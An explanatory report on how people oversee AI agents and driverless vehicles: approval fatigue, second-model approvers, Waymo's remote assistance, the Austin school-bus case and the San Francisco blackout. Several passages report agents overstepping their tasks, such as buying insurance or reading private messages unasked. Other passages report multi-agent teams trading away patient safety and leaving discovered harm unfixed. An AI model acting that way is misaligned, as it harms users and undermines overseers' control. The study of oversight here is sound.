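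The interruption rate doesn't measure how many harmful actions people stopped. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help.

In the sample of tool calls from other companies' products, 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Anthropic treats this figure as an upper limit, because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. The people involved also didn't necessarily approve the calls. Involvement fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible, though some may have come from tests and simulations, which Anthropic couldn't separate from real use. The data come from one company and end in early 2026, and nearly half the calls were for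 software engineering.

### Approval fatigue

People who answer many similar prompts tend to stop paying close attention to what they approve, an effect called approval fatigue. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

Other research suggests that many people don't read the prompts. In a study of 16 users, *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) found that only three read them carefully and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, while a third said they had become less careful over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about agents and files, and in 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval.

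The 93% acceptance rate alone doesn't show that users are careless. If 7% of requests deserve refusal, a perfect reviewer accepts 93%. A reviewer who refuses 7% at random has the same acceptance rate but lets through nearly every harmful action. Users also refuse harmless actions, for instance when they prefer another approach.

Researchers can't tell careful reviewers from careless ones without knowing which requests people should have refused. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day, in sessions that averaged about 11 minutes. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and seven went beyond them, such as buying travel insurance or reading private messages. The 34 participants who had to approve or block each action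 allowed 94.1% of the necessary ones but blocked only 59.6% of the others. If one action in 100 had gone beyond the tasks, reviewers with these rates would have accepted 93.6% of requests, close to Anthropic's figure, while allowing about four in ten of the actions they should have blocked.

Some of those approvals may have been deliberate. Thirty of the 34 allowed the assistant to call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many travellers would welcome. Excluding that call, the 34 approved about a third of the actions that overstepped.

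A builder can similarly measure the shop's own reviewers by planting requests they should refuse among ordinary ones in a test copy of the system. The builder records how many planted requests the reviewers catch and how many legitimate ones they block. The test needs enough planted requests, because a reviewer who catches all 20 could still miss about one in seven in the long run. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) applies the same principle to the design of approval screens, with 80 volunteers each deciding on 12 requests, some unsafe and some legitimate.

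Changes over time are hard to interpret without such a test. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public projects. Overall approval rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments on the code fell by 22% from their earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so the reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient. Yu and colleagues favour fatigue as the explanation, but they didn't measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments.

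Showing people fewer prompts may not make them more careful with those that remain. Yan had another group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. For each kind of action, they could allow it, forbid it or choose to be asked every time. They chose to be asked in 114 of 140 rules. Their prompts fell from 18 to about 11, but they approved 67% of the overstepping actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group asked about every action. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the comparison is not fully randomised.

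### A second model as approver

A second model can allow or block each action in place of the person. Anthropic tested one on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which five are harmful. At these rates, the second model would block about four of the five. It would also block about four of the 995 harmless actions, so roughly half of its blocks would be correct.

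| Approver of 1,000 actions | Harmful actions stopped | Harmful actions let through | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Second model, at Anthropic's rates | 4.15 | 0.85 | 4 |
| People, at the rates in Yan's study | 3 | 2 | 59 |

If the misses are independent, there is a 61% chance that at least one of the five harmful actions gets through. Anthropic had only 52 overstepping actions to measure the miss rate on, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The comparison with people is also rough, because Yan's participants were not experts and judged different, mostly milder actions. An engineer who reads each request carefully may do better than either the second model or Yan's participants, though few people could read 1,000 requests that way. Anthropic warns that the second model does not replace careful human review where the stakes are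 high.

A builder might have the second model refer suspicious actions to a person instead of blocking them. In a third group in Yan's study, a model referred all seven overstepping actions to the participants, who approved 46% of them.

### Interrupting instead of approving

Anthropic argues that oversight depends on a person being able to intervene when it matters. A person who has to approve each step gives hundreds of harmless requests as much attention as the one that matters. If they watch the work as a whole instead, they can notice that the agent has misunderstood the task and correct it before it builds another 50 steps on the mistake. Anthropic advises governments against requiring approval of every action, which would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It has a commercial interest in this advice, because frequent prompts make its product slower to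 use, but the evidence on approval fatigue supports it.

An agent can also stop on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code did this more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions make oversight easier, but Anthropic hasn't established that Claude stops at the right moments, and an agent that is confident in a wrong answer has no reason to ask.

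The main objection to relying on interruption is that it works only if the person can see the problem before the agent does something irreversible. Anthropic acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test, compare and review it before release. In law or medicine, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it.

People can miss an agent's mistakes even when it keeps a detailed log. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a technology company use an agent that operates a web browser. The agent displayed its plan, actions and screenshots, and the employees could take over at any time. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. In another task, the participant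 believed a log that recorded three items added to a food order, although the basket contained only two.

The researchers then designed a clearer display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. In a further test, 12 people found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and those who missed an error were more confident that the agent was right. People may also not watch the agent at all. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues described scrolling through YouTube while a coding agent worked.

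Most agents need a combination of the two methods. If 0.8% of the shop agent's actions were irreversible, as in Anthropic's sample, an engineer would receive eight approval requests for every 1,000 actions. The engineer could examine those eight properly and supervise the other 992 by watching the agent and reviewing the results. The builder should count the shop's own irreversible actions first, because an agent that writes to customers all day will take far more of them.

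### Responsibility in teams of agents

When several agents share a job, the person in charge may expect them to catch one another's mistakes. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this in November by giving the same tasks to a single agent and to a team of one manager and eight coders, all running on the same model.

In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95% of cases, and the business goal was to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Catching 95% of the cases in the test would cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

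The teams sacrificed more safety than single agents did. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Claude models tested, teams caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than single agents. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, and five or less for the other two models. In a second task, recommending news articles while avoiding misinformation, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at three points, and was 12 to 17 points for the other models. A builder therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on a different task.

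Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the assembled program on real data, less likely to discover that it would harm patients, and less likely to try to fix it if they discovered the harm. In a statistical analysis, these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task, but the evidence was weaker in the news task. The Claude model that labelled the behaviours had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

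Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one coder the safety lead, responsible for the finished program and authorised to change any file. This made the teams nearly as safe as the single agent in most cases, though with Opus 4.6 they were still eight points behind in the news task. Srinivasan and colleagues did not test models from other companies.

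A person who approves each agent's work separately can make the same mistake as the team, because eight acceptable pieces of code can form an unsafe program. The person should approve the assembled program after seeing it run on realistic data. Giving a safety lead authority over every file conflicts with granting each agent only the permissions it needs. The shop can reduce that conflict by limiting the lead to the separate copy of the code, from which an engineer still decides what to merge.

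## Supervising a vehicle from the driver's seat or from a distance

People also supervise vehicles, mainly in three roles. A driver supervises an assistance feature in an ordinary car. A safety operator sits in a test car, ready to correct an automated driving system that is still in development. A remote assistant sends guidance to driverless vehicles from an office that may be in another country.

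| Role | What the person sees | Time to respond | What the person can change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver supervising assistance | The road itself and the dashboard | Often a few seconds, perhaps with no warning | Steering, brakes and whether the feature is on |
| Safety operator | The same, often with a display of what the system detects | The same | The same, and whether the test continues |
| Remote assistant | Camera images and a drawing of what the car detects | As long as the car can safely wait | The answer to the car's question, or a suggested lane or path |

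Two people supervising from inside a car can do anything a driver can, but only after they notice a problem. A remote assistant usually can't brake or steer, so the car has to stay safe even if the assistant doesn't respond.

### Why attention falls as the automation improves

Someone driving by hand has to pay attention, because the car soon drifts out of its lane if they stop steering. With an assistance feature on, a driver can look at a phone for five seconds and find the car still in the middle of its lane. After a few hundred such glances, looking away seems safe. A better feature makes fewer mistakes, so the driver has fewer chances to learn that looking away is dangerous.

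Reagan, Teoh and colleagues (2021) measured drivers' inattention in *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial*. They lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom drove a Volvo that could control its speed and steer within its lane. After a month, the Volvo drivers using this feature were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel, as they were at the start. The group was small, but safety operators can lapse in the same way, as the one in Tempe did.

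Better automation can make the car and driver together less safe if the driver becomes less attentive. In an invented example, a feature makes a dangerous mistake every 10 hours and an alert driver misses 1% of them, so one mistake goes uncorrected every 1,000 hours. The carmaker then reduces the rate to one mistake every 100 hours, but the driver relaxes and misses 20%. Now one goes uncorrected every 500 hours, although the software makes a tenth as many mistakes. A carmaker that measures only the software's error rate would miss this effect.

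A driver who has looked away also needs time to look up, work out what is happening, choose a response and carry it out. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* and found an average take-over time of about 2.7 seconds. A car at 65 mph travels almost 80 metres in that time. The averages in individual experiments ranged from under one second to almost 20, and people responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a device. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people resume control in a simulator when there was no emergency. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds, so a designer who allows only for the average driver will leave many people too little time.

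Takeover times are usually measured from an alert. That fits a Level 3 system, but a Level 2 system may give no alert, so its driver also needs time to notice the problem. A driver can also grab the wheel within a second without knowing that there is a motorcycle alongside.

Carmakers use driver monitoring to keep people attentive. A sensor in the steering column can detect a hand on the wheel, but a driver with a hand on the wheel may still be reading. A camera can track where the driver is looking, though not whether they are thinking about the road. The car also has to respond effectively when attention lapses, for example by sounding a warning and then slowing down if the driver ignores it. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, rated these safeguards in 14 partial automation systems. It rated 11 poor, only one acceptable, and none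 good, its top rating.

Marketing can weaken the warnings. In a filing with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) argued that ride services using Level 2 cars should tell passengers that the driver must monitor the car continuously. It also asked the regulator to stop such services from calling themselves "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". That rule would benefit Waymo by restricting its competitors, but a driver who believes the car drives itself has less reason to watch the road.

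An employer can do more to support a safety operator than a carmaker can for a customer, such as limiting shifts, adding a second person and reviewing recordings from the cabin. But an operator can only see what the system would do by waiting to intervene, which leaves less time to prevent a crash. A company can reduce this problem by telling operators to intervene whenever they are in doubt, then using a simulation to estimate what the car would have done.

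### How a remote assistance request works

Remote assistants don't watch vehicles continuously, so they don't have to stay alert through hours of uneventful driving. Aurora (2026), which operates driverless trucks, compares its assistants to the dispatchers who advise human truck drivers. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) rejects a similar comparison with aircraft dispatchers, because they follow a flight from start to finish, while Waymo's assistants respond only when a car sends a request for help.

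Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a construction site where cones could be closing either of two lanes. Together with Waymo's letter to Senator Edward Markey in February 2026, it shows how a request proceeds:

1. The car sends a question, such as which lane the cones close. It remains in control and keeps using its own sensors while it waits.
2. Software assigns the question to a free assistant who is certified for that kind of request.
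3. The assistant looks at live images from the car's exterior cameras and a 3D drawing of what the car detects. The assistant can also rewind the video.
4. The assistant answers the question, marks a lane as closed, asks the car to use a particular lane, or proposes a path.
5. The car compares the advice with its surroundings at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it.
6. The assistant returns to a pool to wait for a request from any car in the fleet.

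According to Waymo, remote assistants answer a car's questions in "a matter of seconds" on average, and the car resolves most of them itself before an answer arrives. In one recorded case, a car waited before taking a path an assistant had suggested because a cyclist was about to enter it.

In Motional's version, the car typically comes to a safe stop and sends a plan with its request for help. If traffic is blocking a pick-up area, for example, the remote assistant can approve the plan or suggest an alternative, such as changing lanes twice to get around the queue. Approving a plan is faster than devising one, but presenting a ready-made plan could also encourage the kind of automatic approval that people give to coding agents.

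Some remote assistants can move the car as well as give advice. Tesla's can move a car a short distance forward or back. As a last resort, they can also drive it, but they can take control only when the car is going 2 mph or less, and they can go no faster than 10 mph. Waymo has a tool that moves a stopped car from a fast road onto the shoulder at 2 mph with fixed steering angles. Waymo told Markey it had never used the tool outside training.

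Remote staff also help after a crash or in an emergency. The NTSB found that after a Waymo car hit a pedestrian in Santa Monica, an assistant in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) describes a police officer who had to move a Waymo car during the response to a shooting. He took about 30 seconds to get into the front seat and then, while in contact with Waymo, nearly a minute to switch off the automated system and drive the car into a garage.

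A remote assistant has to understand a scene quickly without having seen what led up to it. Waymo measures its assistants on both correctness and handling time. These goals can conflict, because an assistant who rewinds the video to be sure takes longer. Fatigue is also a risk. May Mobility gives assistants a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora uses 12-hour shifts with breaks.

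### What the companies told the Senate

In February 2026, Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how they use remote assistance. His office published the results on 31 March in *Remote Back Seat Operators*. None of the companies disclosed how often people help their vehicles.

The companies gave several reasons for not disclosing how often their cars request remote help. Waymo called the number a trade secret and argued that it reveals little about the system's performance, because cars resolve most of their questions without help. May Mobility said that companies don't measure requests in a standard way, so comparisons could mislead. Motional disclosed that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% in 2026. The drop shows that the cars got better at passing these obstacles relative to handling other problems, but not how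 often they need help overall.

Waymo has a point about the raw count of requests, since a car that sends one as a precaution doesn't depend on the answer. A company could report how many requests its cars make per thousand miles, what share of them had to be answered before the car could continue, and how often the answer changed what the car did. An assessor needs those numbers to judge how much the car does without human help.

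Most of the companies disclosed how long a signal takes to travel between the vehicle and the remote assistant. The average one-way times they reported ranged from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds.

| Company | Usual one-way delay (milliseconds) | Worst case (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 | 500 |
| Motional | 300 from car to assistant, 80 back | Not reported |
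| Nuro | 200 | Not reported |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Not disclosed |
| Waymo | 150 from US centres, 250 from abroad | Not reported |
| Zoox | Not reported | 333 |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car at 30 mph travels about 4 metres. The threshold matters for Tesla, whose assistants can drive cars remotely, though only slowly. It matters much less when a stationary car is waiting for advice, because a person takes several seconds to look at the images and answer. The total time from question to answer, including any wait for a free assistant, is more informative for remote assistance. Waymo's "matter of seconds" is an average, so it doesn't show how long the slowest answers take.

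All seven companies said the vehicle keeps driving itself and can reject dangerous advice. Several said it will stop safely or pull over if the connection fails. Zoox wrote that even if a remote assistant sees outdated images, the car won't act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk".

In February, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or one assistant for every 43 cars. About half of its assistants work in the Philippines and have local driving licences. The fleet had grown to 4,488 cars by November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo expects its cars to make fewer requests for help per mile as its software improves, so the ratio alone doesn't show whether the staffing is adequate.

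### A wrong answer in Austin

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that had stopped on the other side of the road to pick up children. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. Texas law requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a Waymo car that stopped near a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant answered. There was no crash. A month earlier, Waymo had issued a recall to update its software because its cars were passing stopped school buses.

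This account is preliminary, and NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations* lists the case as ongoing. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The investigators have not determined why the assistant answered wrongly, and their account doesn't include the assistant's response time or a description of the images the assistant saw.

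Markey's office argues that the case casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. It also asks whether the assistant had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. Both explanations are less likely because the assistant was in the US. Waymo's assistants with foreign licences work abroad, and signals from its US centres usually take about 150 milliseconds. The lights and stop arms were active throughout, so a delay that short is unlikely to explain the advice.

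The doubt about whether a car can reject bad advice is harder to answer. A car can reject a path that would hit a cyclist, because its sensors have detected the cyclist. In Austin, the car requested advice about the bus and then followed it, so its own sensor data wasn't enough to keep it stopped. A car is therefore likely to be least able to reject advice when it can't settle a question itself, which is also when it most needs a correct answer.

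The wording of the question may also matter. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" combines two questions, so "No" could mean that the vehicle isn't a school bus or that its signals are off. A wrong "Yes" delays the car for a minute or so, but a wrong "No" could kill a child. A builder could have the car ask separately about the stop arms, or require a second assistant to agree before the car passes anything that might be a school bus. The second assistant should answer without seeing the first answer, but it could still make the same mistake if both look at the same unclear image.

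### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and the company's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that they crossed more than 7,000 that day. In some cases, though, a car first requested confirmation from a remote assistant that it could proceed, and waited at the junction for an answer.

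The timeline below combines Waymo's filing with the city's records, which appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | First dark signals. By Waymo's account, its cars have no notable trouble for several hours |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation and have to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
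| About 3 pm | Waymo starts returning cars to depots because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual volume, and answers slow down |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way, delaying its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the largest number of reports about stopped cars |

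Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes from which, under the regulator's definition, they could not proceed without outside help. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had withheld this number as confidential. Waymo disclosed it three weeks later. The number counts stops, and one car could make several, although SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes "over 1500 Waymo robotaxis" as stalled. After more than 96% of the stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve it after the rest. Waymo points out that the total includes stops for other reasons, such as traffic congestion.

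The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Its emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent most of two and a half hours on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The city believes its records understate the problem because staff were busy with the emergency, but acknowledges that it can't easily separate the effect of the cars from that of the blackout.

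Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new. They worked in smaller outages, but this one produced so many requests at once that a backlog formed. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit traffic signals. It can also mark an area as blacked out, which gives cars there more information so that they request confirmation less often.

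### How a backlog forms

A simple calculation shows how quickly a team with plenty of spare capacity can fall behind. The numbers are illustrative, because Waymo hasn't published how often its cars request help or how long an assistant spends on each request.

Suppose 70 assistants support 3,000 cars and take 30 seconds per request. Each can answer two requests a minute, so the team can answer 140 a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once an hour. That makes 50 requests a minute, which keeps only 25 assistants busy.

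Now suppose a blackout affects 750 of the cars, and each asks for help every three minutes. These cars alone send 250 requests a minute, so the queue grows by 110 a minute. It can't keep growing at that rate, because a car that is already waiting doesn't ask again. If each car drives for three minutes after an answer and then waits w minutes for the next one, the queue levels off when

750 / (3 + w) = 140

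This gives a wait of about 2.4 minutes. At any moment, around 330 of the 750 cars would be standing still. If the other 2,250 cars continue to send a request once an hour and join the same queue, the wait rises to about four minutes.

The company could hire more people, but it would need about 144 assistants to keep up, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. It could instead reduce the number of requests: if each car in the blackout requested help once every ten minutes, the original 70 assistants could answer every request. Waymo's decision to give its cars more information about outages takes this approach. The risk is that it removes some human checks, so the company needs evidence that its cars cross dark junctions safely without them.

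In practice, assistants have different certifications, so not every free assistant can take every request. The order in which assistants answer requests also matters, because stopped cars can block one another. If an assistant clears a car in the middle of a line, that car still can't move until someone clears the one in front.

### How critics interpret the blackout

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that the cause was an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. He thinks Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its cars started having problems. Smart Cities Dive reported that he also called the failure "entirely foreseeable".

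The timeline partly supports the first criticism. Waymo took almost an hour to suspend service after requests surged, and firefighters had moved one of its cars hours before that. At a city hearing in March, Waymo said it had not stopped immediately because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. It also apologised for its poor communication with the city. But reports peaked after the suspension, so suspending service earlier would have helped only if Waymo could also get the cars off the road.

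Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that a car should count as Level 4 only if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help. Waymo classifies its system as Level 4, but Smith considers Level 3 arguably more accurate if the car pauses in a lane of traffic where a human driver would not. His argument depends on what counts as a safe stop, since a stationary car may be safe for its passengers but still block an ambulance. He wants the SAE standard to set minimum requirements for a safe stop.

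Before Waymo confirmed a backlog, Smith had also suspected poor management of the queue. At the March hearing, Waymo described a new system for prioritising problems, but it would not give the ratio of remote staff to cars in operation or a date for increasing its capacity. City supervisors wanted a workforce that could expand quickly in an emergency. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, said the outage showed a need to regulate remote operations. Markey announced that he was drafting federal legislation on delays, staff qualifications and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026).

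San Francisco's agencies asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. A larger blackout or an earthquake could also take down the mobile network, and then having more assistants wouldn't help. The builder therefore has to decide what a car does when it gets no answer. At a dark signal, the car could wait a set time and then cross cautiously by the four-way-stop rule, or it could pull out of traffic before asking for help. If the builder can't show that either is safe at a particular junction, the car should avoid that junction during a blackout.

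## Testing the components and the assembled system

Before a builder lets a car cross a junction without human approval when the traffic signals are out, testers need to find out whether it does so safely. They can test its perception model on thousands of photographs of unlit signals and count how many it recognises. But that score doesn't measure whether the car waits its turn, or how it responds when another driver goes out of turn.

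Testers usually begin with the parts and work up to the whole system, because the early tests are cheap and can't hurt anyone. Road tests are the final check on safety, according to Stanford HAI's *How AI Is Making Autonomous Vehicles Safer* (2022), but they come late because they put lives at risk.

### The order of testing

| Stage | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Component | How often one part is right on known examples, and which examples it gets wrong | What the other parts will do with its output |
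| Interface | Whether two parts agree on the format, timing and meaning of what they exchange | Whether the whole task succeeds |
| Closed-loop simulation | How errors build up, and whether the system recovers | Anything the simulation leaves out or gets wrong |
| Supervised operation | How the system and its supervisor cope with real conditions | What the system would have done alone |
| Limited unsupervised operation | How the system copes alone in a small area or with few permissions | Rare events, and problems that appear only at a larger scale |

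Builders can easily skip the interface stage because each part has already passed its own tests. Even if the online shop's model and database had both scored perfectly, the harness's time limit would still have led to prices 100 times too high.

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) reports an interface fault that did not show in the final score. In one version of the harness, a model had to search for a tool and then run it through a separate command. In 95 of 96 attempts at medical calculations, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B found the tools but called them directly by name, and the harness rejected those calls. The model scored the same as it did with directly available tools, but used three times as many tokens.

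In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it sees next. A car drives through simulated traffic that reacts to it, and the shop's agent edits a working copy of the shop, where it has to deal with anything it breaks.

Testing the system without a supervisor on real streets or with real customers shows what it does alone, but only on a small scale. A trial of a few driverless cars is unlikely to reveal a backlog like the one in San Francisco, which formed when hundreds of cars needed help at once.

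A change to any part can invalidate earlier test results, and parts change often. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites research showing that popular coding harnesses release more than two versions a day. A builder who can't repeat the tests that often can stay on one tested version and update it on a schedule, with exceptions for urgent security fixes.

### Recorded data and closed-loop driving

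Testing a driving planner on recorded data takes much less computation than running a full simulation. Testers give the planner a moment from a past drive and score the trajectory it proposes. The recording continues the same way whatever the planner proposes, so this kind of test (called open-loop) can't show whether a small error would grow or the car would recover from it.

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?*, compared the two kinds of test. They gathered published results for 15 planners, eight of which had complete scores on both NAVSIM and Bench2Drive. NAVSIM scores a single four-second trajectory while other road users follow their recorded paths. Bench2Drive, which is closed-loop, sends the planner along 220 short routes in a simulator where other road users react. Its driving score is the share of the route completed, multiplied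 by a penalty for each fault, such as 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian or 0.7 for running a red light.

The researchers then calculated the correlation between the planners' ranking on each recorded-data score and their ranking on the driving score. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Score on recorded data | Rank correlation with closed-loop driving score |
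|---|---|
| Distance from the human driver's path | −0.36 |
| Avoiding collisions | 0.45 |
| Keeping a time margin before a collision | 0.59 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.71 |
| Making progress | 0.83 |
| Overall NAVSIM score | 0.90 |

The distance figure comes from a separate set of seven planners. The correlation is in the right direction, since a smaller distance is better, but one this weak among seven planners could easily be chance. The overall NAVSIM score is a much better guide, though not a perfect one. SafeDrive had the best recorded-data scores for avoiding collisions, keeping a time margin and staying on the drivable area, and it came third overall. In the closed-loop test it came fifth of the eight, with a driving score of 66.8, while the best planner scored 89.2.

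Wang and colleagues attribute this to SafeDrive's caution, which they argue led to penalties for driving too slowly and running out of time. They may be right, but they don't list the penalties SafeDrive received, and they say the scoring rules behind these results mostly count slow driving separately. SafeDrive also made more progress on the recorded data than two of the planners that beat it in the simulator.

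A builder who picked SafeDrive because it had the best collision score on recorded data would have got one of the weaker planners in closed-loop simulation. The study doesn't show that SafeDrive is less safe than its rivals, however. Its driving score was only seven points behind the next planner's, and the same planner's score can vary by about five points between runs. A low driving score also doesn't have to mean danger, since a car that stops and blocks the road may hit nobody.

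Such reversals could happen because small errors accumulate or because other road users react to the car. A car that drives slightly too slowly for four seconds loses almost nothing, but over a whole route it may miss a green light and fall further behind. Cutting in front of another car looks safe if that car keeps to its recorded path, but a real driver might brake or swerve. *iPad* (2025), which introduced a driving planner, compared 20 saved versions from its training and found that those with better collision scores on recorded data tended to do worse in closed-loop tests. It suggests this may be because the recorded road users don't react.

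Component scores can still be informative. In *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (2023), common object-detection scores correlated strongly with driving performance in simulation. But all the detectors in that study fed the same planner, and another planner might depend on different details. More accurate detection can also make a car less safe if it takes longer to compute. At 30 mph, a car travels another 2.7 metres before it starts to brake if detection takes an extra 0.2 seconds.

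A weakness of closed-loop tests is that their designers must decide how the simulated drivers behave. *DriveE2E* (2025) notes that software-controlled road users can act unrealistically. Its own simulator has them follow paths recorded from real traffic, so they move realistically but don't react to the car being tested.

Tests based on recorded sessions run into the same problem sooner with software agents. Engineers can give a new model the log of an old session and see what it does next. Once the model issues a command that differs from the one in the log, the log no longer contains the right result, so the engineers need a working copy of the system to continue.

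### One language model in several harnesses

The 2026 scores for mini-SWE-agent and Codex came from different models, so the harness's contribution can't be separated from the model's. Liu and Han kept the model the same and changed the harness, running seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bug reports. They also repeated many of the runs unchanged to see how much scores vary by chance.

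They ran four of the models on 445 tasks. The percentages below are for three of those models. Where there are two numbers, the second is from a repeat run. The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 cover the 391 tasks that all three harnesses completed.

| Harness | Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 78.2 | 82.7, 84.0 | 95.1 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 79.3 | 82.7, 80.9 | 93.1 |
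| OpenCode | 70.1 | 82.9, 84.3 | 93.4 |

Qwen3.8-27B did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode than in the other two harnesses, probably because of a small difference in how OpenCode handles long responses. When a response reached the length limit, Claude Code prompted the model to continue, but OpenCode didn't. In OpenCode, 34 attempts ended at the limit, and 33 of them failed. Passes on the affected tasks rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 with a higher limit, which fits this explanation but could be chance.

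On the 45 hardest tasks, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash passed 27 in both runs with OpenCode, compared with 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent, so OpenCode isn't simply a worse harness. Most differences between harnesses were no larger than chance. On the hardest tasks, changing the harness reversed 13% of results, the same share as repeating the run unchanged, while changing the model reversed 26%.

Other studies also found that the model usually matters more than the harness, but that particular pairings can perform very badly. In the medical tasks, Wang, Zhao and Ding attribute 58% of the variation in scores to the model, 24% to the harness and how well it suits the model, and 18% to chance. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on 274 office and software tasks. Nine of the models varied by 5 to 9.5 points between harnesses, though some of that variation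 may be chance because each combination ran only once. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, ranged from 25.9 to 65.1. However, *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found that three leading models kept the same ranking in all three harness settings it tried.

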